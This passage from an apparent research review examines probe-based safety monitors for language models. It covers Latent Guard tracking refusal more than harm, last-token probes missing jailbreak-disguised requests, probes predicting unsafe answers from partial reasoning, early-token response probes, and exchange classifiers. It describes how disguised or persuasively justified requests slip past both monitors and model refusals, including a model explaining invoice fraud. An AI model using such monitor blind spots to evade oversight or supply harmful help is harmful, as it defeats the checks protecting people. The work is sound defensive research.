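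The later reading has an advantage over the refusal itself because it can show that the model came close to refusing, while a refusal is all or nothing. At the median, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those that the string matcher counted as answered. The entire gain over the refusal itself comes from the second group, but, as the first section mentioned, the string matcher often miscounts replies as answers. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that it had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

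If those 135 are typical, about nine in ten of the "answered" harmful prompts didn't lead to a harmful response. A monitor that flags them may correctly identify the request as harmful, but it isn't predicting harmful output. The monitor also caught some full compliance, with three or four replies complying outright in a sample of twelve it flagged.

Training on more harm labels gave further evidence that the later reading is mostly about refusal. More labels should improve a probe that detects harm, but they made the linear probe at the template token worse. It went from 8.2 points above the model's refusal with 100 examples per class to 2.5 points below it with 2,000, and its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 beat the refusal by a median of 4 to 10 points, and those with $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less gained at most 3.

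The one exception came when Mishra and colleagues set the false-alarm rate using only the harmless prompts with alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then beat the model's refusals by about 47 to 57 points at either position, even though they were mostly independent of the model's decision. Text classifiers trained on the same examples did not beat the refusals. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the instruction token mostly exchanged one kind of false alarm for another, since it flagged 59% of the harmless requests written in the style of an attack, while the model refused 4%.

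A probe that copies the model's refusal decision is still useful for forecasting refusals, but it makes a poor safety check because it tends to miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. This is clearest for harmful requests with a persuasive justification, of which the models refused only 4.7%. For example, Gemma-3-12B explained how people fabricate invoices after a request that presented itself as fraud prevention, and neither Latent Guard reading flagged it. Llama Guard 3 also missed it, so some of these prompts are hard to recognize as harmful.

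Each threshold in these comparisons depends on only about 24 harmless prompts per model, so the exact percentages could change noticeably with a different sample. The study also has no probe on response tokens, so it compares two readings of the prompt and can't show what reading the response would add.

### When the last token misses a disguised request

A probe on the last prompt token can also give a low score to a harmful request that it would easily recognize if the request appeared alone. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on the final token of undisguised prompts in three models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The same harmful requests then appeared in the test both as written and inside text designed to get past the model's safety training. XSTest supplied harmless requests that sound dangerous.

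The table gives the percentage of each type of prompt that the detector flagged. The "whole prompt" columns come from a second method, described below.

| Model | Plain harmful, last token | Disguised harmful, last token | Disguised harmful, whole prompt | Harmless, last token | Harmless, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 98.1 | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 97.0 | 32.5 | 15.0 |
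| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the disguised requests, but the probes already flag a quarter to a third of the harmless ones. A larger probe didn't reliably improve detection. The standard version compresses the state to 64 numbers, and raising that to 1,024 increased detection to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo3.

Doda applied the same probes at every token of the prompt to see whether the information was present elsewhere. Across the three models, the probes had missed 696 disguised requests at the last token. In 279 of these, software could find the original request inside the disguise by matching its tokens, and in all 279 the probe gave a high score on those tokens. The score fell by the end of the prompt.

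High scores in the middle of a prompt are very common, even when the prompt is harmless. A detector that flags a prompt whenever any token scores high flagged every disguised request, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score within a harmless prompt averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.229. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores elsewhere may not mean much. A high score at the request is therefore only weak evidence that the probe recognized it.

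The second method gives better evidence. Doda compressed the states to 64 dimensions and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to plain harmless ones. These models describe a sequence as moving between a few unobserved conditions. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the user's part of the prompt, divided by that part's length. Although neither model was trained on disguised prompts, the method recovered 90% to 94% of the last-token misses and flagged fewer harmless prompts than the original probe did.

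So a low score at the last prompt token doesn't mean the model's states lacked the information before generation. Bulut's readings similarly lost a signal late in math solutions, but here the loss happens before the model writes anything.

It's less clear that the second method detects harm. The disguises add a lot of distinctive text that the XSTest prompts don't have, so a detector could do well by separating prompts that look like attacks from those that don't. Doda's main comparison lacks the natural control, which is a set of harmless requests in the same disguises.

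Mishra and colleagues included such a control, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in similar attack-style wrapping. They scored each detector by adding the share of harmful prompts it let through to the share of harmless prompts it flagged, so guessing gives 1 and lower is better. Latent Guard scored between 0.78 and 0.96 at the instruction token in every model. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50, so the text contained usable information about which requests were harmful, and Latent Guard missed most of it.

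Mishra and colleagues' results also suggest a reason for the misses. If the state at the last template token partly reflects whether the model will refuse, a disguise that gets the model to comply will also lower the score there. Testing this would require recording which of the disguised requests each model answered. If the models answered most of the missed requests, a last-token monitor would be least reliable when the response is harmful.

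### Predicting a harmful response from partial reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used a probe to predict whether a model's final response would be safe, which here means a refusal. All the requests were harmful, so recognizing harmful requests couldn't help the probe, although it could still tell from the prompt which ones the model tends to refuse.

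Chan and colleagues used five open reasoning models. In most of them, extra training on math and science reasoning had weakened the original safety training, so up to 75% of the responses were unsafe. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. Each benchmark's automatic evaluator labeled the answer, and a linear probe read the final-layer state at the end of the last sentence before the cut.

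The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of responses the probe called safe that were safe) and recall (the share of safe responses the probe called safe). For the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model with 500 tokens of reasoning, the probe's F1 was between 69 and 74 out of 100 on three benchmarks. Classifiers built to detect harmful text scored between 51 and 59 on the same reasoning. A reasoning trace can acknowledge that a task is illegal and still lead to instructions for it, so whether the reasoning is harmful isn't a good label for whether the response is.

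The probe's advantage over text was less consistent for other models. It had the higher F1 score on both distilled DeepSeek models tested with 500 tokens of reasoning. But on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a text classifier had the higher area under the precision–recall curve, which evaluates the ranking at every threshold, by 61.1 to 54.2. On the Qwen version, the two were about equal by that measure.

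Chan and colleagues applied the probe after different fractions of the reasoning trace to test how well it predicted the response that followed the complete trace. F1 rose roughly in a straight line, from about 50 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with the full trace. The curve was almost the same for traces of up to 500 tokens and traces of up to 4,000.

The F1 before any reasoning is low. In the main data for this model, 27% of responses were safe, so calling every response safe would give an F1 of about 43, and the probe did only slightly better. Ri and colleagues' probes for refusal did much better at the first thinking token on their harmful prompts, although AUROC and F1 aren't directly comparable. Chan and colleagues also reused a probe trained to predict the answer immediately following a piece of reasoning, rather than fitting one for the start of this curve.

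Probes trained for the exact distance did no better, though. When they were given at most five sentences to predict the response many sentences later, their F1 fell to between 35 and 40. With 30 to 40 sentences, they kept an F1 of about 50 to 60 even when predicting 50 sentences ahead. One possible reason for the weaker results is that these probes had less training data. The benchmark has only 313 prompts, and a probe for one exact distance gets at most one example from each trace, while the general probe can train on many points along it.

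The rise in F1 is the best evidence here that reading the model's output improves predictions of harmful responses. But without several traces per prompt, we can't tell whether the sampled reasoning determines the outcome or only makes it easier for a linear probe to detect.

### How much of the response the judge reads

Probing only the first few tokens of a response seems a natural compromise between warning early and having more of the response to judge. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) tested probes on averages over the first 1 to 20 generated tokens, using attacks that supply the start of the model's reply as if it had already agreed. The reported AUROC for Mistral-7B fell from 1.000 with one token to 0.947 with twenty, while for Llama-3.1-8B it hardly changed, going from 0.997 to 0.987.

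In November 2026, Mitra added a note to the paper explaining that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported. These scores are therefore not evidence for or against early prediction, although at face value they would mean that one token is enough and that reading further adds nothing.

The design would have made the scores hard to interpret even with correct code. The basic training set had 90 samples, and most attack tests had 40 prompts per model. With 40 prompts, even zero observed failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9%. Mitra also chose a new layer for each number of tokens, picking the one with the highest AUROC. Each reported score is therefore the best across many layers, and a difference between the 1-token and 20-token scores could come from the choice of layer. A clear signal at the first token also counts for only a twentieth of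 a 20-token average, so the score can fall as tokens are added even if the later tokens carry information.

A more general problem is that the labels may reflect agreement rather than harm. In a related test with unfamiliar attack wordings, the judge that labeled responses for harmfulness was given only the first five tokens, the same ones that the probe read. Those tokens are often something like "Sure, here's how to", which a judge with no other text may count as harm. The probe then gets credit for detecting agreement, though the response might go on to give dangerous instructions, a harmless summary or a refusal. Mitra recognized the problem and repeated the test with a 30-token window. For Qwen-2.5-7B at the same layer, the detection rate fell from 62.5% to 14.3%, while for Llama it rose from 75% to 100%. The same note applies to these figures, but the flaw in the labels doesn't depend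 on them.

A fair test can let the probe stop after one token, but the judge has to read enough of the response to see what the model actually provided. *ForeSight* labels the complete response for this reason. Reading a long stretch of the response isn't enough by itself, as Mishra and colleagues' miscounted replies show.

### Judging the response together with the prompt

A response can be ambiguous without the prompt that produced it. A list of ingredients written in code words may look like a recipe to someone who hasn't read the instruction that defined the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) makes this argument for an "exchange classifier", which first judges the prompt alone, then keeps judging the output in the context of that prompt as the model writes.

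Anthropic's researchers expected an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and response together, to work better against attacks that use metaphors, substitutions or coded language. They tested it with human red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers past the safeguards, and found that their standard input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier without any special training. This helps in comparing prompts with responses, because the same classifier can score a prompt with and without its response, and any difference in score comes from the added text.

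The red-teaming compared the new design with Anthropic's previous system, which used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. It therefore tests whether to judge the two together, and doesn't isolate how much the response adds to the prompt. It also measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat, which can't be converted into an AUROC and compared with the probe results above. With an exchange classifier, an operator can use both readings, blocking a plainly harmful request before generation and waiting for some output before judging an ambiguous one.
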